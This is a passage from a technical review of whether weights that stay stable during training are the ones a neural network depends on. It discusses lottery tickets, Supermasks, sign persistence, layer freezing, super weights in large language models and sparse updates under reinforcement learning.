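Another part of the gap probably comes from weights like B. The digit network has 300 weights for every pixel, 235,200 in all. In the usual encoding, a pixel that is black in every training image sends a signal of zero, so its 300 weights never receive a gradient. They keep their small starting values while other weights grow, so pruning by magnitude tends to remove them. Frankle and Carbin found that most pixels kept many of their outgoing connections while a smaller group kept few, and noted that pixels near the image's edges carry little information about the digit. Keeping the weights with the smallest displacement would preserve all 300 connections from a pixel that is always black.

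The surviving weights' movement did contain some information, though. Weights that started small were more likely to be pruned, at least in the later layers, so Frankle and Carbin tried removing the smallest weights *before* training. The resulting networks did worse than winning tickets given new random starting values. A weight's final value is its starting value plus its movement, so the movement must have made final size a better guide than starting size.

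All of these experiments measure how well a set of connections learns the task a second time, which is different from how much the trained network relied on those connections.

### Which weights to keep

Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with other rules for choosing which weights to keep. Each rule used only a weight's starting and final values. They compared the rules with random selection on a digit classifier and three small photograph classifiers.

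| Weights kept | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest at the end | among the best two rules |
| Grew most in magnitude | as good, and slightly better in two of the four networks |
| Moved furthest | could match or exceed the full network |
| Large at both the start and the end | could match or exceed the full network |
| Smallest at the end | worse than random |
| Small at both the start and the end | worse than random |

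Growth and displacement differ for weights that change sign. A weight that goes from −0.40 to 0.40 has a displacement of 0.80 but hasn't grown. The growth rule was one of the two best, so counting movement across zero didn't seem to help. But for a weight that starts small, such as A, growth, displacement and final size are nearly equal. These experiments therefore can't show that movement matters apart from magnitude.

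Zhou and colleagues did not test keeping the weights that moved least. The closest evidence comes from the three pairs of opposite selection rules they did test. Whenever one rule in a pair beat random selection, its opposite did worse than random. If the same holds for displacement, and keeping the weights that moved furthest beats random selection, then keeping those that moved least would do worse than random. This is a guess, but testing it would take little compute.

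Zhou and colleagues also examined what should happen to the weights that a rule rejects. Pruning sets them to zero and holds them there. Holding them at their starting values instead usually made the networks perform significantly worse, except perhaps when very few weights were left. At high pruning rates, a mixture did better than either method. It set a rejected weight to zero if training had moved it towards zero, and to its starting value if training had moved it away. Reversing that rule gave worse results than choosing at random which rejected weights to set to zero.

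Their explanation is that removing a weight does little harm when the value it gets is close to the one training would have given it. Magnitude pruning meets this condition because it only zeroes weights that ended up near zero. Pruning by displacement may not, because a weight that starts and stays at 0.80 has a displacement of zero, but setting it to zero still changes it by 0.80.

A weight that grows a lot during fine-tuning does not necessarily end up large, because weights start fine-tuning with very different sizes. As the previous section described, Sanh and colleagues found that growth was the better guide to which of a language model's weights to keep when very few were to remain, and final size was better when most were to stay. A weight's stability during fine-tuning was not evidence for either keeping it or removing it first.

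### Networks whose weights never moved

Zhou and colleagues found that a weight can matter without moving at all. They took an untrained network with random weights, set some to zero and left the rest unchanged. When they kept the weights that would have been large after training, the network classified handwritten digits with nearly 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They called such a selection a Supermask.

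Accuracy rose to about 80% when they added a second condition, keeping only weights that would have both been large after training and kept their sign. It rose again when they replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign. Finally, they left the weights fixed and used gradient descent to learn which ones to keep.

| Method | Digit classifier | Six-layer photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
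| Large final weights with unchanged signs | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| The same, with constants in place of the starting values | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Learned selection of starting values | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Learned selection of constants, rescaled | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary training | 97.7% | 78.3% |

Rescaling here means multiplying every remaining weight in a layer by the same factor, to make up for the ones removed.

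In the third row, every weight the network uses has a displacement of exactly zero, and the digit classifier is still right 95.3% of the time, so a weight doesn't have to move to be important. All the information is in which weights were kept, but displacement can't identify them, because the rejected weights hadn't moved either before the selection removed them.

The sign condition is also the only case here in which a stability measure helped to choose weights. The reason seems specific to untrained networks. If training would have changed a weight from −0.40 to 0.40, keeping it at −0.40 gives it the wrong sign, so removing it is better. But once the network had been trained, choosing by final size alone did slightly better than also requiring an unchanged sign. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because, when too few weights had kept their sign, their rule filled the remaining places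 with randomly chosen weights that had changed sign.

### Resetting a trained layer

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset a single layer of a trained image classifier to its starting values and left the other layers as they were. Resetting some layers lowered accuracy only a little, while resetting others lowered it to chance. They found no obvious link between how far a layer had moved from its starting values and how well the network tolerated resetting it.

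Even a clear link would not have shown that layers that hardly change are unimportant, because resetting a layer to its starting values has no effect if the layer never left them. The table compares resetting with ablation for two of the example weights and a new one, E, which starts at 0.80 and never moves.

| Weight | Start | End | Change caused by resetting | Change caused by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
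| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.78 | −0.80 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

Resetting a weight to its starting value measures how much the network depends on what the weight *learned*. Resetting E does no harm, however much the network depends on its value. The same was true of the last layer of ResNet-20 when Lan and colleagues froze it at its random starting values, because a reset would have changed nothing.

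Replacing a layer with fresh random numbers is a better test, because it also destroys the starting values. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (Gavrikov et al., 2024) applied this test to image classifiers with the same architecture and training data. The training method strongly affected which layers were critical. Improved training recipes and self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, made early layers more important and left later ones underused. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, had the opposite effect. So a link between a layer's stability and its importance in one network may not hold in a network trained by another method.

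### Signs that survive from the start

Of the five stability measures, sign persistence has the strongest evidence that the property being preserved matters. Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets failed when given fresh random starting values. Zhou and colleagues found out why by drawing new values, shuffling the old ones among the surviving weights, or replacing them all with a constant. Each method did worse than the original values. Keeping every weight's original sign improved all three, and the shuffled and constant versions then did about as well as the original ticket.

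Frankle and Carbin got results that fit this explanation when they added random noise to a ticket's starting values. Noise half the size of a typical starting value barely affected accuracy, and with noise three times the typical value, the ticket still did better than a fresh random draw. If the starting values follow a bell curve, the smaller noise changes about 15% of the signs and the larger about 40%, whereas a fresh draw changes half. Many of the tickets' starting values were larger than average, so the noise probably changed fewer signs than this.

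Signs also matter in networks that have finished training. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) describes experiments on networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Randomising the network while preserving its pattern of signs kept accuracy high. Reducing every weight to one of two values was harmless for easy tasks but reduced accuracy to chance on hard ones, so the sizes matter too. Noise that flipped the signs of some small weights could even improve accuracy. It seems that the pattern of signs as a whole is important even though many individual signs, particularly those of small weights, are not.

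Whether a sign persisted is a separate question from whether it is important now. Most weights keep the sign they were randomly given at the start of training, and Sakai and Ichikawa tested how random the resulting patterns are. They examined two image classifiers, one fully connected and one convolutional, and TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. In one test, they counted how often each of the 512 possible sign patterns occurred in blocks of nine neighbouring weights. The patterns were almost as varied as those from tossing a coin nine times. Other statistics of the sign patterns also closely matched those of random ones.

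Their theory of why signs persist depends on two probabilities. The first, h, is the chance that a weight which is well away from zero ever comes close to it. The second, g, is the chance that a weight which has moved away again comes back. Provided no single step is large enough to jump across zero, the chance of at least k full sign changes is at most

h × g^(k − 1)

With h = 0.1 and g = 0.2, at most 10% of weights change sign once or more, 2% twice or more and 0.4% three times or more. Sakai and Ichikawa estimated h and g for models with between about 30 million and more than 10 billion weights, and both were lower in larger models. Signs were also more persistent with large batches and with a learning rate that falls during training. None of these conditions involves what a weight does, so a weight that starts far from zero and is updated in small steps will keep its sign whether or not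 the network depends on it.

Sakai and Ichikawa then showed that the initial signs don't have to be random. Before training a small language model that predicts one character at a time, they generated a regular pattern of signs from a pair of thin random matrices. They started every weight well away from zero and penalised weights for moving back towards it early in training. Very few signs then changed, and perplexity rose by about one point. That could be a noticeable decline in performance for a model that only chooses among characters, but milder settings still prevented many sign changes with little decline.

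The network could evidently learn to work with signs that someone else had picked. Training adjusts the sizes of the weights to suit their signs, and by the end the network may depend on those signs because everything else has been fitted around them. If so, the dependence results from the signs' persistence and is not the reason training kept them. Sakai and Ichikawa did not study what the signs do for the trained network, so this remains an interpretation.

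Sign persistence would be of little use for finding individual important weights, even if every important weight kept its sign. Suppose 1% of a network's weights are important, all of those keep their signs, and so do 90% of weights overall. Learning that a weight kept its sign then raises the chance that it is important from 1% to 1.1%. A changed sign would be more informative because it would rule a weight out, but only if no important weight ever changes sign.

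### Freezing settled weights

Engineers already use stability measures to save computation. If a weight has stopped changing, they can freeze it at its current value instead of continuing to update it. Chen and colleagues' method for devices that train a model together, described in the first section, freezes individual weights. Other methods freeze larger groups of weights during fine-tuning.

Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021), in *AutoFreeze*, fine-tuned a version of BERT with 12 blocks of layers. They first compared each block during fine-tuning with its own final state and found that the earliest blocks came close to it within one pass through the data. That comparison needs the final weights, so they designed a substitute that works during training. At regular intervals, it adds up each block's gradients and compares the length of the total, Δ, with the previous one:

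score = | ‖Δ(previous)‖ − ‖Δ(current)‖ | / ‖Δ(previous)‖

The method freezes a block if all earlier blocks are frozen and its score is among the lowest, for example in the bottom half. Freezing a later block first would save little, because the gradients for the earlier blocks have to pass back through it.

The score is low when the total gradient's length stays the same, even if the gradient is large. A block whose total gradients have lengths 5 and 5 scores zero, so it counts as more settled than one with lengths 0.2 and 0.1, which scores 0.5. Even so, when the cut-off was the middle score, the method's choices closely matched those based on the final weights. On a single processor, Liu and colleagues made fine-tuning up to 2.55 times faster while changing accuracy by less than 0.1%. On one large set of reviews, freezing cut fine-tuning time from 52.5 hours to 27, and storing the outputs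 of frozen blocks cut it to 24.6.

Freezing blocks without checking whether they had settled could do much more harm. When Liu and colleagues trained only the last few blocks on a small dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 87% to 76.5%. So the score does identify blocks that need no further training. But the frozen blocks still processed every piece of text, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without them.

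Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GradES*, applied the same idea to individual weight matrices in models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. After the first half of fine-tuning, they added up how much every gradient in a matrix had changed since the previous step, and stopped updating the matrix once the sum fell below a threshold. Fine-tuning became 1.57 to 7.22 times faster, and average accuracy on language tasks rose by up to 1.2%, which they attribute to less overfitting.

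The matrices in the attention layers settled first, two to three times faster than those in the layers between them, and the key and value matrices were the earliest of all. Part of this may be an effect of size, because a sum over a small matrix has fewer terms and falls below a fixed threshold more easily. Whatever the cause, settling early doesn't justify pruning these matrices or calling them essential. The value matrix produces the information that an attention layer passes on, so setting it to zero would stop the layer from passing on anything. Wen and colleagues contrast freezing with pruning, since a frozen matrix still carries signals forwards and gradients backwards.

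A method that ignores stability makes these results harder to interpret. *TimelyFreeze* speeds up the training of models split across several processors, where each processor spends part of its time waiting for the others. It calculates what share of the weights to freeze at each stage to reduce the waiting, then chooses those weights at random. This made training an 8-billion-weight Llama model up to 40% faster, with comparable accuracy. On image models, it cut training time by up to 25%, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

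Random freezing reselects the weights throughout training, so each weight still receives some updates, whereas stability-based methods can freeze a weight for much longer. Still, a network can evidently do without many of its updates even when the frozen weights are chosen without regard to stability. A freezing method that preserves accuracy must therefore be compared with random freezing of the same amount and duration before its success counts as evidence for its stability score. Researchers would also have to remove the frozen weights to learn whether the network needs them.

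## In large language models, do the most critical weights stay still?

Most of the experiments on small networks started with weights that had moved or stayed still and tested whether the network needed them. In some large language models, researchers can instead start with individual weights known to be critical and check whether they moved. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and the model could no longer write coherent text. They call such a weight a super weight.

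### How one weight creates a massive activation

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each position in the list is a channel. Every layer computes an update from the list and adds it back, so what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer includes a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and ends in a matrix called the down-projection. All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are in down-projections, usually in an early layer.

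Output channel j of this matrix is a sum over its inputs:

y_j = Σ W_jk x_k

If one input x_k and its weight W_jk are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the sum, so y_j ≈ W_jk x_k. In Llama-7B, this happens in layer 2 (counting from 0), where the super weight multiplies an unusually large input, number 7,003, and produces an enormous value in channel 3,968, called a massive activation. It has the same size and position in all later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrank this activation by 75%.

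Yu and colleagues also used this to find super weights. They ran a single prompt through the model and recorded the largest input and output of every down-projection. Where both spiked in the same layer, the position of the input spike gave the weight's column and the position of the output spike gave its row. They removed that weight and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared. Most models had three or fewer super weights, and the maximum was six.

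### Removing a super weight

The table gives Llama-7B's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Change to the model | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The other 7,000 largest weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight. Restoring the massive activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also matter in some other way.

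Without this weight, the model gives too much probability to common words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the weight was removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. In each model, some factor above 1 slightly improved average accuracy. So a super weight has to be large, but it doesn't seem to need one exact value, and it could change a fair amount without doing harm.

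Subramanian and colleagues report that the super weights they measured in OLMo-1B, a model with 1.28 billion weights, had an average size of 0.206, about 58 times that of their neighbours. Weights normally start at small random values, so these super weights almost certainly grew a lot during training, like weight A in the first section. Measured by how far they moved from their starting values, they are among the least stable weights in the model.

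It is harder to say whether super weights stay still once they have grown. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have their super weights at the same coordinates before and after training to follow instructions, but this doesn't show how much the values changed. None of the experiments in this section tracked a super weight's value through the original training. Apple, where Yu did this work as an intern, lists how super weights acquire their influence during training as a question for future research. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from its training, so an easy way to start would be to read the two known super weights of OLMo-1B from each checkpoint.

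### Large weights and critical weights

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal test on more models. In some, they zeroed the weights at coordinates that Yu and colleagues had identified from activation spikes. In five others, they zeroed the two largest weights. They measured accuracy on a four-choice science test, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
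|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2, from spikes | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6, from spikes | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1, from spikes | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3, from spikes | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
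| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

Size alone doesn't identify a critical weight, so magnitude is unreliable as a pruning score. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with a maximum of 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing the Qwen weights made no difference.

Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that some models have no super weights, but the table isn't enough to establish this. The models in the lower half differ from the others both in design and in how the weights were selected. Searching those models for activation spikes would distinguish between the two explanations.

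Other work suggests that models differ. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, which fills in text by gradual refinement instead of one token at a time. It reports that removing the channel with the largest activations reduced LLaDA-8B to repeating the same tokens, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths problems only slightly.

An activation spike doesn't guarantee that a weight is critical either. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. All the models had spikes, but zeroing the suspected weights destroyed only Qwen3-MoE's output. Its three super weights belonged to experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical.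 Some spikes appeared with one prompt but were absent from an average over 100 others. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples, though their removal test covered only two weights.

### Training only the super weights

If a few weights matter so much, training only those might be an efficient way to adapt a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on the science questions and compared it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

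| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Trained weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super weights and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% |

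Training the super weights reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while training the same number of random weights improved it. The comparison with random weights used one random seed and one model, but the gap of 38 percentage points is large.

However, most of the weights in the "super weights" rows can't be super weights in Yu and colleagues' sense, because their list has only two for OLMo-1B. The trained weights are the largest in the model according to one passage, but came from activation spikes according to another. Either way, a set of 4,096 must consist mainly of weights that nobody has shown to be individually critical.

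The step size may explain much of the collapse. Training took about 420 steps, with 2,251 questions, batches of 16 and three passes through the data. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate, 0.0001, at each step, so a weight could move up to about 0.04 in total. The trained weights changed by 8.19% on average, which for a weight of 0.206 is about 0.017, nearly five times the size of a typical neighbouring weight. If the random weights moved equally far, they changed by several times their own size without harming the model.

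The effect of changing a weight depends on the input it multiplies. A change of 0.017 has little effect if the input is small, but it changes the output fifty times as much if the input is fifty times larger. All the runs used the same learning rate, and one of the neighbourhood runs was plainly unstable, with its loss rising from 2.00 to 201.92. The experiment suggests that the model can't tolerate large uncoordinated changes to these weights. It doesn't establish that they are untrainable, because a lower rate might have prevented the collapse.

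### How much of the stability was built in

Subramanian and colleagues also report that super weights "remain stable under LoRA training". Their average magnitude fell by only 0.03%, and every one stayed among the largest 1% of weights. This appears to support the stability hypothesis.

But the LoRA run trained only the attention matrices, so no weight in the down-projections could change, whether it was a super weight or a useless one.

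The small remaining change presumably comes from large weights elsewhere. Only 52% of OLMo-1B's 100 largest weights are in down-projections, so some of the others may be in attention matrices. Even for those, individual weights could have changed by much more than the average of −0.03%, since increases and decreases cancel out.

A second figure, an average change of 0.15% under LoRA, measures weights in the attention matrices that have the same row and column numbers as the super weights, not the super weights themselves. Some super weights have no counterpart there. For example, OLMo-1B's attention matrices have 2,048 columns, but one of its two known super weights is in column 8,041. The comparison with the 8.19% change under direct training therefore involves different weights in different matrices.

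The run with LoRA on the down-projections would be a fair test because the super weights could change in it. Comparing their changes with those of random weights in the same matrices, in both absolute and relative terms, would show whether fine-tuning changes the super weights less than others.

Subramanian and colleagues also identified the 1,000 weight positions that LoRA fine-tuning changed most, then trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without freezing. Training could evidently do without changing these weights, though the experiment didn't test whether the finished model depended on them.

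### Does high curvature hold super weights still?

Subramanian and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect stability. A weight's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to its output channel, multiplied by the weight's input. If a super weight's input is M times the typical input, its gradient is M times as large as those of other weights in the same row, and its curvature is M² times as large. An optimiser that divides the gradient by the curvature would therefore move the super weight only 1/M as far as the others.

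They acknowledge that Adam doesn't do this. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, which is also M times larger for the super weight, so both weights take steps of about the same length. They argue that the higher curvature still constrains the super weight, because overshooting increases the loss more.

The formula for Adam in the second section supports a weaker version of this. In that formula, a weight's variance is proportional to √C/h, where C is the gradient noise and h the curvature. Both are M² times larger for the super weight, so its variance is 1/M of the typical one. With M = 50, its standard deviation would be about seven times smaller than is typical, provided the window is long enough. The formula describes jitter around a minimum, so the weight could still grow steadily, as it must have done earlier in training.

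Measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the theory little support. Some inputs were 40 to 50 times the average in a few layers, and 5 to 10 times in most. By the theory, the curvature at suspected super weights should have been at least 25 times that of ordinary weights, but the average ratio was only 2.48. The median was 0.86, so the suspected super weight had lower curvature than a random weight in at least half of the comparisons. Small perturbations gave similar results, with an average ratio of 3.39 and a median of 1.09.

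Subramanian and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to measurement noise and point to the largest ratio, 74.5. But the theory compares weights in the same row, whereas the random weights came from anywhere in the matrix, including rows whose output may affect the loss much more strongly. The suspected super weights had also not passed a removal test. For now, the idea that curvature keeps super weights from moving is a reasonable guess without direct evidence.

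### Massive activations during training

Researchers know more about the activations that super weights create. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) build on a 2025 study they also worked on, which tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median one in 188 layers of the Pythia models. A curve with five adjustable parameters fitted this ratio's growth with an average R² of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit).

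This ratio can rise while the massive activation shrinks. McClendon and colleagues found that, in a model with 51 million weights, the largest activation in one layer peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. But the ratio kept rising to about 400 because the median fell faster.

The channels that hold the massive activations settle early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that were largest at the end of training were already the three largest at about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-weight model, the largest channel was first 221, then 308, then 207, and it had stopped changing by about step 5,000 of 40,000.

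Which channels win is mostly a matter of chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410m models trained with different random seeds:

| Seed | Top three channels |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

Early checkpoints could therefore help researchers find the important channels in a particular training run, but not in a different run. In Pythia-410m, the channel in fourth place also looked promising before it collapsed, so a high early rank doesn't guarantee that a channel will be important later.

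This stability is in a channel's *rank*, and the weights behind the channel can keep changing. Many weights in different layers add to the same channel. In the 51-million-weight model, their combined length grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation declined, because each unit of weight produced less activation (3.2 instead of 4.2). The channel ranked first throughout, so it would have appeared settled in a statistic based on the channel, even though its weights were still growing.

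Some evidence suggests that training actively maintains these large activations. McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write to the top channel, resumed training, and saw the activation grow back. When they made the activation too large during the period of decline, training removed 73% of the excess. Training removed 71% when they spread an equivalent excess over 16 large channels, but only about 20% for a small random channel. This correction therefore seems to depend on the overall size of the activations and not on which channel holds them.

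Ablating channels one at a time can also understate their combined importance. Massive activations occur mainly at an "attention sink", a token (usually the first) that receives attention when no other token is especially relevant. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m's training, removing one of the eventual top three channels reduced attention to this token by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

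Weight decay would shrink these channels if nothing opposed it. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients are about a hundred times too small to offset the decay, but Adam amplifies them enough by dividing by gradient size. McClendon and colleagues measured this opposing effect in channels that survived and channels that later collapsed. The values for the two groups overlapped, so even measuring what keeps a channel large couldn't identify which channels would last.

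### Weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged

Another way to measure stability is to compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after such training. Between 68.5% and 96% of their weights appeared unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from a dataset.

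They studied one 7-billion-weight model in more detail:

- 72% of its weights were never updated.
- 8% received updates that cancelled out.
- 20% formed the active subnetwork, meaning the weights that ended up with different values.

The active weights were spread through nearly all the matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with the other weights frozen. Accuracy on a set of maths problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% when every weight could change, and the two models' final weights matched to within 0.0001. That match is less impressive if training moved most weights by no more than about 0.0001 anyway.

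The sparse changes don't seem specific to reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91.2% of the weights stayed unchanged after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had generated itself, compared with only about 7% after preference-based training on unfamiliar answers. Training may change little when the model already assigns high probability to the training text.

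### Updates lost to rounding

Many of these weights may have received updates too small to show up. Language models usually store and use weights in bfloat16, which has only about eight bits of precision. An update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size can disappear in rounding.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight updates in models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. Miahi and Belilovsky predicted from the sizes of the weights and of Adam's steps alone that rounding would hide 95% to 98% of the updates.

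Rounding affects large weights most. At the learning rate used in the study, 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes, while Weight A, at 0.80, needs about 1,000. A large weight can therefore look more stable than a small one even if both receive the same updates.

Training programs often keep a more precise copy of each weight. Small updates add up in this copy until the rounded value changes, so a smaller share of weights stays unchanged over a whole run than over a single step.

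Mukherjee and colleagues introduced another error by counting two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight of about 0.001, the next number bfloat16 can represent is 0.0000076 away, so a real change can go uncounted. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a threshold that scales with the weight's size. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two kinds of training is real, but the exact percentages depend on the threshold.

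When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a separate finding that training entirely in a more precise format eliminates it. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that the plain SGD optimiser leaves even more weights unchanged than AdamW, probably because AdamW enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise hide.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding isn't the whole explanation, because the same regions of a model change in different runs. They compared five runs that began from the same model but used different data and training methods. Within one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows and columns.

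Some of this overlap could still come from rounding. All five runs began with the same weights, so rounding would tend to hide changes to the same large weights in each. When Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of the model without changing what it computes, the overlap disappeared. They take this as evidence that the model's internal geometry steers the updates. But rotation also changes which weights are large, so a comparison that matches weights by size would be more convincing.

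### Vital, useless or already adequate

None of these reinforcement-learning experiments removed the unchanged weights from the finished model. Mukherjee and colleagues only froze them, which leaves them in use. An unchanged weight could be useless, like B in the first section, or it could be essential and the new training gave no reason to change it.

One recent result suggests that many unchanged weights have little influence on the answers, at least for small changes. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, prove that a weight's average gradient is limited by its Fisher score:

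|average gradient| ≤ (strength of the training signal) × √F

In reinforcement learning, the signal's strength is how much the reward varies between answers to the same question. A weight with a low Fisher score can have a large average gradient only if that variation is large.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with maths problems. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher scores included 47.4% of those with the largest gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training only the top 0.1%, chosen before training began, gave 85% of the improvement from training every weight, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse.

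This suggests the opposite of the stability hypothesis, since the weights with the most influence on the answers have the largest gradients. But a weight with a large gradient doesn't necessarily move far under Adam, and the proof covers only a single step, not a whole run. A low Fisher score also doesn't mean that a weight is safe to remove (see the third section).

Zhu and colleagues' results make it harder to dismiss the unchanged weights as unimportant. They approximated each weight matrix by its few strongest patterns and called the largest entries of that approximation its principal weights. Reinforcement learning tended not to change these, while supervised fine-tuning did. Training only the principal weights worked worst of the selections they tried, while training small weights outside that group closely followed the full training run. The principal weights may contain much of what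 the model already knows, so leaving them alone could help preserve it. They are also large, so rounding can more easily hide changes to them.

A super weight could easily be among the unchanged weights because its updates are too small to register in bfloat16. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.206 needs roughly 270 steps in one direction before its bfloat16 value changes, and a useless weight of the same size with the same updates needs just as many. Telling critical weights from useless ones requires zeroing unchanged and changed weights of similar size and comparing how much the model's performance drops.

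## How well do cheap scores predict the effect of ablation?

In small networks, researchers can remove the weights one at a time and compare the damage with the scores meant to predict it. Most of these comparisons test magnitude or gradients, and hardly anyone has tested stability this way. The comparisons also show that ablation itself can give misleading results, which would affect a test of stability too.

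### Single weights in image classifiers

The most direct comparison is in Qitao Chen and colleagues' *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They set weights of trained image classifiers to zero, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each removal. Then they ranked the weights by size and by accuracy lost. Only about 25% of the weights in the top tenth by accuracy lost were also in the top tenth by size. Two unrelated rankings would share 10%, so size predicts the damage, but only weakly.

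The true overlap could be higher. One of Chen and colleagues' test sets had 6,000 images, so accuracy could take only 6,001 values, while ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights. Millions of weights must therefore tie, and ordering them arbitrarily pushes the overlap towards 10%. Measuring loss instead of accuracy would have separated more of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that single-weight effects in the ResNets are close to noise, and they trust the ranking most for the much smaller LeNet.

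They also added the same amount to every weight in a tenth of ResNet-18's weights at a time. On small colour photographs, accuracy fell by 45 points for the largest tenth, 15 for the next largest and 1.3 for the smallest, compared with 6.3 for a random tenth. So the large weights were more sensitive as a group, even though size poorly predicted which individual weights mattered.

In a third experiment, Qitao Chen and colleagues zeroed one tenth of the weights, held them at zero and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. The two ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the one containing the largest weights. When they divided that tenth into narrower bands, the networks recovered almost fully from losing most of them, but losing a band near the top 0.1% caused lasting damage. The top 0.1% of ResNet-18 is about 12,000 weights, so the result doesn't show which individual weights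 are critical. None of these results has an error estimate.

### Neurons removed in every combination

Removing each part on its own doesn't show how the parts work together. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, removed neurons in many random orders and recorded how much accuracy changed with each removal. A neuron's average change over all the orders is its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each contributor's share of a joint result.

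They compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights in digit classifiers with 5 to 200 neurons in the hidden layer. Without a penalty on large weights, the correlation was near zero, as described in the first section, only in networks with up to about 50 neurons, which was just enough for the task. Larger networks had a higher correlation. With a penalty, the correlation was high at every size.

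This may be because the penalty makes the network rely on a few neurons. In a 200-neuron network trained with a penalty, removing the 40 most important neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 made no difference. A network trained without a penalty still had 50% accuracy after its 40 most important neurons were removed. When neurons contribute about equally, their importance doesn't vary much, so there is little for weight size to predict.

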